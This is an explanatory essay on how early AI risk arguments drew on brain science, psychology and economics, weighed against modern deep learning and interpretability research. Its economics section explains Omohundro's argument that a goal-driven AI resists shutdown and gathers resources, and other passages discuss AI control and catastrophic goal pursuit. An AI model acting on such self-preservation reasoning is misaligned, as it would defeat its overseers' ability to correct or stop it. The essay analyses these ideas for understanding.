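# What early AI risk arguments took from cognitive science and neuroscience, and how it held up

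## The early writers and the sciences they drew on

AI risk is the possibility that machines more capable than people will act against human interests and that people will be unable to stop them. Writers began to argue for it in the middle of the twentieth century. With no advanced AI to examine, they drew on scientific ideas about the human brain, its evolution, how children learn, and the errors people make when they judge unfamiliar things. Some of those ideas have not held up. Engineers have since built powerful AI, using a method that a few of these writers expected and others doubted. It is now possible to check whether each borrowed idea was right and whether the warning depended on it.

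Deep learning is the training of large artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple units, loosely similar to nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training means feeding the network data, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. Reinforcement learning uses a score in place of correct answers. The system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that whatever earned the reward becomes more likely. Turing described a machine of that kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and reported teaching one "a few things".

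A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The best ones in 2019 were barely coherent, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought. In late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, appeared in November.

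Two more terms come from the study of minds. Evolutionary psychology explains mental abilities and drives by the problems that natural selection shaped them to solve. Two of its founders, Cosmides and Tooby (2002), argued in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* that because evolution built the neural machinery behind intelligent behaviour, knowing how evolution constructs organisms should help to show how that machinery works. A cognitive architecture is the lasting organisation of a natural or artificial mind: its parts, what each does and how they work together.

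### The writers

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, drew on schooling and the psychology of learning when he proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it. In a 1951 lecture, he added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, made the worry more specific. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture printed by IBM, Good (1959) foresaw machines designing better machines until an "explosion" occurred, and left open whether the result would be utopia or human extermination. He drew mainly on neuroscience, especially Donald Hebb's theory that groups of neurons come to represent things by firing together. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming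 that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth, but conceded that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, drew on cognitive science, which studies thinking as information processing. He pictured the mind as a society of simple parts, and in 1984 he pointed out how hard it would be to get machines to do what people actually want. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the neuroscience of the retina to estimate how much computing a brain does. By 1988 he regarded AI as a threat to human existence but still favoured building it.

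Of the early writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed the most from these sciences. A self-taught writer, he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to design an AI that would stay benevolent however capable it became. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) proposed a cognitive architecture with five levels, from lowest to highest: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. His stated aim, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, was to connect the understanding of general intelligence to neuroscience, cognitive psychology and evolutionary theory. He relied mainly on Tooby and Cosmides for evolution, and later also drew on experiments about biased human judgement. His readers came to draw on these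 sciences too. On LessWrong, the web forum that grew out of his blogging, the reference page *Evolutionary Psychology* describes evolution as an "idiot designer" and attributes many human errors to its poor design.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, relied on growth economics and the prospect of whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a particular brain in software from a detailed scan. He was also the best-known opponent of Yudkowsky's view that one AI project might suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, and the two published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, drew on cognitive science and theories of child development. He and Cassio Pennachin edited *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), and not all of its contributors set out to imitate the brain.

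Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had also studied computational neuroscience, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used brain science mainly to judge whether brain emulation was feasible, and otherwise argued from philosophy and the theory of rational choice. Luke Muehlhauser, who took over the Singularity Institute in 2011, used the neuroscience of desire and choice to argue that human values are hard to write down. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), he ranked Hanson among the best-informed critics.

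### The argument and where the science entered it

These writers disagreed about a great deal, and several of them never set out a complete argument. The case that emerged from their work has four steps:

1. Machines can come to exceed human ability.
2. The change may be fast.
3. The machines' goals may differ from human goals.
4. People may be unable to correct them.

The claim about AI's potential abilities drew most heavily on the study of brains. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a good enough emulation would be human-level AI. He also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers who can plan should be able to produce it too, and faster.

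Every step of the emulation argument can be disputed. Roger Penrose denied that computation could match human thought. John Searle allowed that a program might reproduce a brain's behaviour but denied that it would thereby have a mind. Chalmers set Searle's objection aside by defining intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system that only acted superintelligent would transform the world just as much. He also pointed out that copying a brain more accurately does not make it any cleverer, a limit that enthusiasts for emulation tended to overlook. Machine learning, which he listed as another possible route, lacks that limit because engineers can improve the learning method and run it for longer. Engineers have since taken roughly that route, so the claim about ability no longer depends on emulation, though emulation was reasonable support for it in 2010.

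The core argument about how fast AI might improve was Good's observation that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity would be better at designing machines. This argument did not depend on brain science, which was used to add supporting detail. Yudkowsky contrasted human thought, which runs on neurons that fire around 200 times a second, with what faster hardware might allow. Others looked for signs of sudden gains in the evolution of the human brain. Hanson's doubts came from economics, where large gains usually draw on many innovations across many firms.

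Evolutionary psychology mattered most for the claim that an AI need not share human goals. If natural selection gave people selfishness, ambition and resentment, there is no reason to expect a machine with a different origin to share them, or to share human kindness. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned this into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom reasoned that an intelligent alien would at least have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its offspring, while an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. His argument for the thesis needs little biology, however, because he defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. He was careful to limit the thesis to which minds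 are possible, leaving open which ones a given engineering method will tend to produce.

In a stock example from those years, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2001, an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis converts the Solar System into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. The 2026 proof came without such a catastrophe, which is mildly reassuring about how present systems interpret requests. It is weak evidence about the scenario, which concerned a machine with the power to rebuild planets.

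Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that they could not restrain an advanced AI by force, because this was the cautious assumption. The most influential reason for expecting trouble in correcting an AI came from economics.

### Premise, illustration and advice

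A writer on AI risk may cite a fact about the brain as a premise, as an illustration, or as guidance for engineers on what to build. A premise is a claim the conclusion needs. For example, Chalmers's emulation argument has the premise that the brain is a machine. If that premise is false, the argument fails, though his argument from evolution might still hold.

Bostrom asked readers to imagine the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill lying side by side. The two personalities seem very different, he wrote, but their brains would look nearly identical, so the whole human range must be a small cluster in the space of possible minds. This comparison only illustrates the orthogonality thesis, whose logic would be unaffected if anatomists had found that the two brains differed a great deal.

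Some writers advised AI builders to study human intelligence. Good held that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Half a century later, Tooby (2015) still argued in *The Iron Law of Intelligence* that it would be "extraordinarily useful" for AI builders to understand the human-like intelligences that already exist. If engineers reach powerful AI without following this advice, the advice will have been unnecessary, but the danger will remain.

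The same writer could switch between these uses without noticing. In 2002 Yudkowsky did distinguish how far truths about humans predict AIs from how far they help people design them, and he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". A reader, Emil Gilliam, then pointed out that Yudkowsky's AI design looked much like his description of a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not understand a completely alien design well enough to build it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, dismissed his own reply as an excuse, like thinking a flying machine must have feathers. By then he had moved to the more abstract idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything, such as natural selection or a human planner, that restricts the future to a narrow range of outcomes. After that change, much of his case that AI is dangerous no longer depended on his account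 of how human minds work.

### Four verdicts

Each borrowed claim below receives one of four verdicts. A claim is borne out if the evidence supports it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, made irrelevant if AI developers bypassed it so that its truth no longer affects the argument, and open if the matter is undecided. Whether the conclusion drawn from a claim survives is always a separate question, as Turing's example shows.

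Telepathy was one of the objections to machine intelligence that Turing considered in 1950, and he thought the statistical evidence for it was "overwhelming". He worked out how it would affect his imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a person from a computer by their answers. If the questioner asked for the suits of 400 unseen playing cards, guessing should give about 100 right answers. A telepathic man might get 130 right and the machine 104, so the questioner could tell them apart. To prevent this, Turing suggested putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

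Alan Turing claimed in 1950 that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. Later experimenters could not reliably reproduce the results, so the claim is refuted. This did not weaken his case for thinking machines, because he had treated telepathy only as an objection to it.

### A premise from economics

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, provides the clearest case of a premise that owed nothing to brain science. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. In a talk the following year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that he did not care whether a system ran on neural nets, theorem provers or anything else, so long as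 it chose actions likely to achieve a goal.

Omohundro started from the expected utility theorem, part of the foundations of microeconomics. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values the agent places on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Omohundro argued that an agent can be exploited if it does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for each move and go round in circles, getting poorer. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws.

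Suppose such a system has the goal of winning chess games, and expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. An action that cuts the chance of a shutdown by ten percentage points is then worth 100 games to it, and it will take that action unless doing so would lose it more games than that. It doesn't need to fear death to act this way. For the same reason, it has reason to collect energy, matter and computing time, which help with almost any goal, and to keep its goal unchanged, since a future version that preferred draughts would win fewer games of chess.

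Omohundro cited laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and ignored food. He used them to illustrate one way a badly specified goal can go wrong, and his argument for self-protection does not depend on them. Bostrom, who restated Omohundro's idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted that most people file tax returns, but nobody calls that a drive. He added that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, so long as something with its goals continues to exist.

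Mistakes about neurons or evolved instincts therefore don't affect this premise, but it has another weakness. In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko objected that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds settle into maximising expected utility. Others answered that one can always find a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour. He replied, correctly, that this is trivially true if the function can range over whole histories of the world. By that standard, a machine that alternates between two outputs for ever is a maximiser of alternation, but that is no reason to fear it will resist being switched off. Omohundro's conclusion requires a system with fairly stable goals that concern the world and extend into the future. Whether training produces such systems is a question about learning that economics cannot answer.

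## Good's theory of the brain and the machine he predicted

Readers remember Good's 1965 paper for one paragraph on the "intelligence explosion". Its longest section, about twenty of the fifty pages, covers how groups of neurons might store and recall words. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, and that his theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour.

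### Hebb's cell assembly

Good started from the work of Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who published *The Organization of Behavior* in 1949. Hebb replaced the simple reflex with a circuit containing a large assembly of cells, as Wickens explains in *Donald Olding Hebb 1904–1985*. The university lecture notes *Neuropsychology* use the example of a dog, and the process runs roughly like this:

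1. One neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, and the connection between them (the synapse) grows stronger.
2. A child sees many dogs. The neurons that respond to the shape, the fur and the bark fire together, so the connections among them strengthen.
3. In time, activity in some of these neurons is enough to set off the rest. The child hears a bark and the whole group fires.
4. The neurons go on exciting one another for a while after the dog has gone. This circulating activity serves as short-term memory, and the strengthened connections serve as long-term memory.

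The group is a cell assembly, and it stands for "dog".

Hebb's original version had a serious fault: nothing stopped excitement from spreading. Milner (1957), a student of Hebb's, compared the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, to a nuclear reactor, where a small rise in activity damps the reaction down again. In Hebb's cortex, a small rise would instead cause a larger one, until every neuron was firing as fast as it could. The cortex would have only two stable states, "full on" and "full off", neither of which could represent a particular object such as a dog. To fix this, Milner added inhibitory connections, through which active neurons suppress others.

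### Good's subassemblies

Good kept the inhibition and added a central control, deep in the brain, that suppresses the cortex more strongly as the cortex becomes more active. His main addition was the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group of neurons within an assembly. On his account, an assembly dominates the cortex for about half a second and corresponds to a word or a single conscious thought. It then tires and breaks up, but some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. The person is not conscious of them, but they influence which assembly fires next.

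Good used this to explain how the mathematician A. C. Aitken could recite hundreds of digits of pi. If the brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits, the last digit alone cannot determine the next one, since a 6 is followed by different digits in different places. The last six digits are usually enough; for example, 415926 is followed by 5. Because subassemblies fade at different rates, those still active carry a record of the last several digits, which determines the next one.

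Good treated recall as a search by clues, like finding a document from index terms. Neurons are too slow to check memories one at a time, so the search must check many at once. In his formula, when the words B and C have just come to mind, the push towards a third word, A, is |A.B| + |A.C| − |A.B.C|, where A.B means the subassemblies that A and B share and the bars mean their total strength. The last term avoids counting twice the subassemblies that all three words share. If A shares a strength of 30 with B and 20 with C, and 5 of that is common to all three, the push is 45. The word with the strongest push is most likely to come to mind.

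Good similarly proposed that a statement's meaning to someone is the difference it makes to what that person is likely to think next. For each possible next thought, he took the thought's probability after hearing the statement, divided it by its probability after hearing the statement's denial, and took the logarithm of the result. If "the ferry has sunk" makes the thought of lifeboats 100 times as likely as "the ferry has not sunk" does, the value for lifeboats is 2 in base ten. He compared the statement with its denial rather than with silence because the effect of hearing something after silence depends on how far the listener already believed it.

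A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. Good was describing a brain and did not propose training a machine to predict text, but his account is closer to a language model than to the AI programs of his day that proved theorems by explicit rules. He saw why counting which words occur together would not be enough. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, too many to estimate from any sample of text, yet people can tell that "ferry" goes with "fare" without having seen the two together, because they know about buses. He suggested grouping words by which other words they appear with, and sketched a way to give every word and document a list of numbers, so that the correlation between two lists would measure relevance. Language models also represent words as lists of numbers, which they learn in training.

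### The forecast

| Good's prediction | What developers have built | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A highly parallel machine with a very large artificial neural network | Large neural networks on chips that do many calculations at once | Borne out |
| Learning by positive and negative reinforcement | Networks that first learn to predict text, then usually undergo reinforcement learning | Partly borne out |
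| Instruction like that of a child, made easier by a robot body | Language models that learn mainly from huge collections of text, without a body | Largely refuted |
| Great facility with ordinary language | General-purpose systems based on language models | Borne out |
| Meaning left largely to the network | Networks that learn how words are used without anyone writing down definitions | Borne out |
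| Ultraintelligence more likely than not before the end of the twentieth century | Nothing close by 2000 | Refuted |

Good thought a machine would probably need to work in parallel, as the brain does. He expected electronic parts to pulse perhaps a million times faster than neurons, but the cortex has so many neurons working at once that speed alone seemed unlikely to make up the difference. He put their number at about five billion. The usual modern figures are about 16 billion for the cortex and 86 billion for the whole brain, from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists dissolved brain tissue and counted the cell nuclei. The larger count makes parallel working look more necessary, but it also raises his cost estimate. He thought a hundred billion dollars might pay for simulating a whole brain at ten dollars per artificial neuron, which implies ten billion neurons. At that price, 86 billion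 neurons would cost 860 billion dollars.

Good also suspected that builders could make up for a less ingenious design by spending more money. He wrote that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and so might a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion. Artificial and biological neurons differ too much for anyone to check those figures, but the general idea has held up well, since much of the progress in deep learning has come from making fairly simple networks larger.

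Good reasoned that a machine fluent in language would be quicker to teach, and that something like natural language might be essential to scientific imagination. The success of language models supports his emphasis on language, though it cannot show that language is necessary. He was most wrong about dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which would put its arrival between 1972 and 1989.

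### Learning from errors

Good was right about the network but wrong about how its connections would change. Hebb's rule is local, meaning that a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Good's version gave each artificial synapse a fixed set of possible strengths. A synapse that helped activate or inhibit a neuron would have a small chance of moving up one step, and an idle one would have a small chance of moving down.

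Deep learning uses gradient descent instead. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the network's error, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.5 and receives an input of 2, so the output is 1, and the correct output is 0. With the squared error and a step size of 0.05, gradient descent lowers the weight to 0.3 and the output falls to 0.6. A simple Hebbian rule with the same step size raises the weight to 0.6, because both ends of the connection were active, and the output rises to 1.2, further from the correct value.

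Good expected reward and punishment to guide learning and correct mistakes. But a reward sent to the whole brain shows only that something went well, not which of its billions of synapses were responsible. Gradient descent solves this problem by calculating backwards from the error through each layer of the network. Researchers still don't know whether the brain can approximate that calculation. The question no longer matters for AI, because developers could use gradient descent without answering it.

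They did not need much other brain science either, despite Good's claim that designers would have to understand more about the brain or human thought. The brain was a useful source of ideas, since artificial neurons began as a simplified picture of real ones, but the systems' abilities then came mostly from training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but not why it results in the behaviour they see. Good himself had allowed in 1959 that engineers might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. No machine yet fits his definition of ultraintelligence, which requires far surpassing every human intellectual activity, but his claim about what designers would have to understand is refuted for the powerful systems that do exist.

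Good's warning about control is more serious because people didn't need a theory of thought before they could build a thinking machine. Such a theory would have given them at least some idea of how the machine worked. Instead, researchers have to examine the insides of trained networks to find out.

### Looking for assemblies in trained networks

Good rejected the idea of "one concept, one neuron" in 1959 because he thought it would waste most of the brain. He preferred a comparison with punched cards. A librarian indexing documents can give each index term its own random set of holes, and punch the sets for all of a document's terms into one card. Different terms will share some holes, but confusion is rare if the card is large enough. The system works best when about half the positions on a card are punched, so if each card carries m terms, each term should use a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/m) of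 the positions. Good took m to be 20, because the game of twenty questions is reasonably fair, and got about a thirtieth. A word would then occupy a thirtieth of the cortex, a figure he called not much better than a guess, and each neuron would serve in a great many assemblies.

For some years, research on artificial neural networks seemed to support Good. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the patterns before trying to interpret them.

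In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had mostly been a misreading. Cammarata retrained an old image-recognition network, InceptionV1, with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Roughly 90 per cent of these cases had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs turned out to have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and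 how much weak activity is included.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron fires when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and also when it concerns who wrote one of the Gospels, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

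This separates two ideas that Good's slogan combined. He was right that a memory involves many neurons, but he probably overestimated how often one neuron serves unrelated concepts, at least if artificial networks are any guide. Some researchers still take the older view, and *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the premise that many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Convincing evidence therefore has to include predictions or interventions that could fail. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this kind in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Using their written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, a second model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage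 with 95 per cent accuracy against random text.

Tigges and colleagues also found that silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests few neurons matter at any moment, but the result came from one model. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or piece of a word fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even the lower share is well above Good's thirtieth. These results complicate understanding a whole model more than they contradict Cammarata, because a neuron can have one clear function even when a few hundred thousand are needed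 at once.

Some of these neurons form small groups with a shared function, and in that respect they resemble a cell assembly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb to match its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their effect on the choice, kept the top ones working and set all the others to their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly normal performance. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons carried the intermediate step from city to state, and altering their activity changed the answer.

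Good proposed that two ideas are associated largely through the subassemblies they share. The closest match to these subassemblies comes from *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025), which finds groups of neurons that are active together in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Related concepts reuse some of the same groups.

Hebb's mechanism is missing, however. Gradient descent formed these groups, and activity in a standard language model passes through the layers in one direction for each word, so no group sustains itself by reverberation. The model instead draws on stored results from earlier words. Good's claim that his theory would partly explain the machine holds for shared groups of neurons, but not for how they form and persist.

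Readable neurons could help people check what a model has learned. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than a keyword search but worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of these appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

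## The modular mind

Good treated the cortex as much the same throughout, and thought any word might occupy a thirtieth of it, scattered across the whole. By the time Yudkowsky published his design for an AI, the psychologists he relied on most saw the mind as a collection of modules. A module is a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of task, such as recognising faces. If intelligence comes from having the right collection of modules, a single network with a general method of learning should never become intelligent, however large it grows. Engineers have since built such networks, so this idea is easier to check than most of those borrowed from the study of the mind.

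### What counts as a module

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, popularised the term in a 1983 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he associated with modules. Such a module covers a narrow subject, works fast and automatically, and gives fairly simple results. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. It has its own area of the brain, develops on a regular schedule and breaks down in a characteristic way. Most importantly, it cannot use information from the rest of the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer measures them, because the visual system cannot use the measurement.

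Fodor thought that only perception and language were modular. Reasoning could not be, because anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe. He wrote that even botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if someone thought of a way to connect them.

Tooby and Cosmides went much further, proposing that the mind consists largely of innate modules and that natural selection shaped each one for a particular problem, such as finding food or choosing a mate. They argued for this view, called evolved modularity, on the grounds that specialised mechanisms solve recurring problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so selection would have favoured them for reasoning as well as perception. Modules for reasoning could hardly be sealed off in Fodor's sense, so Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, proposed defining a module by its specialised function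 instead. This definition makes the theory easier to defend but less informative, since almost any part of a working system has some function.

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) is closer to engineering. It describes a child's ability to build a tower as an agent called Builder, which uses simpler agents to find a block, grasp it and put it in place. None of the simpler agents contains any knowledge of towers. Minsky thought that minds get their power from the variety of such parts rather than from any single principle, and that children acquire many of the parts as they grow up.

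Learning can also produce a specialised brain region that did not evolve for its task. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently few people could read, so natural selection had no time to build a module for reading. Yet a region in the left half of the brain, in roughly the same place in nearly every literate person, responds strongly to written words. A scientist who didn't know the history of writing might easily mistake this region for an evolved reading module.

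### The argument against simple principles

Yudkowsky built on Tooby and Cosmides in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence depends on many parts that do different jobs inside the mind and need one another. He compared them to the heart, which is no use for catching prey directly, but without which the whole body stops.
2. Evolution added these parts one useful step at a time, with no preference for simple, general designs.
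3. An AI designer may replace a part with something better. A designer who leaves one out, and puts nothing in its place, will probably not get general intelligence.
4. Most AI researchers had nevertheless pinned their hopes on a single principle, such as logical deduction or parallel processing. Yudkowsky called this "physics envy", because physicists really do find simple laws beneath complicated events.
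5. Neural networks are another such principle. Engineers can train them on many kinds of problem, but a network is a tool and falls well short of a mind. "Genericity is not the same as generality."

Yudkowsky concluded that engineers would have to design a system of many specialised parts. Enthusiasts had advertised early neural networks as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He replied that they should have claimed at most the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong.

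The argument's third premise does not follow from its second. Evolution is a simple process that produces very complicated organisms. A simple learning method might likewise produce a network with many specialised parts, without the designer needing to know what they were. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt that a mind could have a simple structure, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a simple method could make a complicated mind, which is what deep learning attempts.

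His own design had five levels, each dependent on the one below. Language models have rough counterparts to all five but get most of them in a different way.

| Level | Yudkowsky's plan for an AI | Rough counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programmers write it | Programmers write it, and it is fairly short |
| Senses | Programmers design layers that pick out features of the AI's surroundings | The network learns its own features from data |
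| Concepts | The AI forms them from experience and stores them | The network forms them in training and stores them in its weights |
| Thoughts | The AI combines concepts into temporary mental images | Temporary patterns of activity as the model reads and writes |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict and plan | Step-by-step reasoning, often in written form, which reinforcement learning improves |

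To show how the levels fit together, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He pictured a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. The word "triangular" had changed only the bulb's shape, the flat triangle had become solid, and the edges had become smooth because sharp glass cuts people. A bare label in a database can do none of this, so he inferred that a concept must be a pattern that can recognise things, alter mental images and combine with other concepts. Mental images, in turn, need a sensory system to form in.

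On his account, a sensory system finds what stays the same while appearances change. Human eyes have three colour channels, which are too few to tell apart all natural surfaces but just enough to correct for the three main ways daylight varies, so a leaf looks green at noon and at sunset.

This theory was Yudkowsky's main reason for saying that intelligence without senses had failed. Early AI programmers had stored knowledge as a web of labels, with "hamburger" linked to "food". If every label were replaced with a random code, he wrote, no one could deduce whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". He compared the programmers to people who don't know how addition works and try to build a calculator by listing every sum, which would take 18 billion billion entries for 32-bit numbers. He conceded that "we tried it and it didn't work" is far too general an argument by itself, because it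 would also show that intelligence needs two legs, which the failed programs lacked as well.

### How uniform is the cortex?

The main rival to evolved modularity is the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that little is innate beyond a general learning method, a reward system and a rough layout. The idea goes back to the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he used electrodes to study the cortex of cats and found that neurons directly above and below one another responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. He concluded that the cortex consists of many similar columns, and in 1978 he proposed that all its areas perform the same basic operation, so an area would be visual only because its input comes from the eyes.

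If Mountcastle was right, sending signals from the eyes to a different area should make that area visual. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) tested this in ferrets. The researchers operated on six animals one day after birth, destroying one of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eyes and cutting the input from the ears to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for hearing. Fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns at various angles and recorded the activity of the auditory cortex.

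In a normal visual cortex, neurons that respond most strongly to the same angle sit together, and at certain points the preferred angles fan out like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex developed both features, and its neurons were as selective for angle as those in the visual cortex of normal ferrets. Dye tracing showed that its internal wiring had changed too. Each site connected to about 12 separate patches of cells, as in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex. But the map was cruder, with larger and less regular patches and only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, against 4.5 in visual cortex. The input had shaped much of the circuitry, but the tissue had apparently set limits. The maps came from only four rewired animals and three normal ones.

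In a companion experiment, rewired ferrets responded to light as something they saw, even when only the auditory cortex could process it. Destroying that cortex left them largely unable to detect light. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but deny that the auditory cortex had taken on a new function. The ferrets could detect light and tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but nobody showed that they used the new sensitivity to angles. Makin and Krakauer suggest that the auditory cortex applied a general operation, detecting a signal, to an unusual input. This explanation partly supports Mountcastle, because if hearing and vision areas perform similar operations, they are less specialised than evolved modularity would suggest. The ferret experiments cannot show whether an area for hearing could become one for planning or language.

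Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. When Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two blind experts in 2011, the echoes activated cortex that normally serves vision. In *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults* (2024), Norman, Hartley and Thaler trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people to echolocate for ten weeks. With the two groups combined, primary visual cortex responded more strongly to echoes after training. Norman and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the idea that each sensory area belongs strictly to one sense. Ten weeks is a short time for an adult brain to build a new circuit, though, so the training may have strengthened existing links with hearing. Makin and Krakauer argue that most apparent cases of rewiring work this way.

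The evidence for built-in structure is also substantial. Anatomists have known for a century that the same areas appear in the same places in almost every human brain. A small injury can remove the ability to recognise faces, see colours or perceive movement, and leave the rest of the mind intact. A foal can walk and follow its mother within hours of birth.

Two of these facts support evolved modularity less than they seem to. An area's position may reflect where its inputs arrive, and the reading region has a regular position although nobody is born with it. Selective injuries show that the adult brain has specialised parts, but not how they became specialised. Many of these parts also do more than one job. The area that responds to faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, once known as the speech centre, helps recognise and plan actions. The foal's skills are harder to explain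 by learning, because it has had almost no time to learn. Supporters of universal learning attribute them to the brainstem, an older part of the brain whose circuits they accept are innate.

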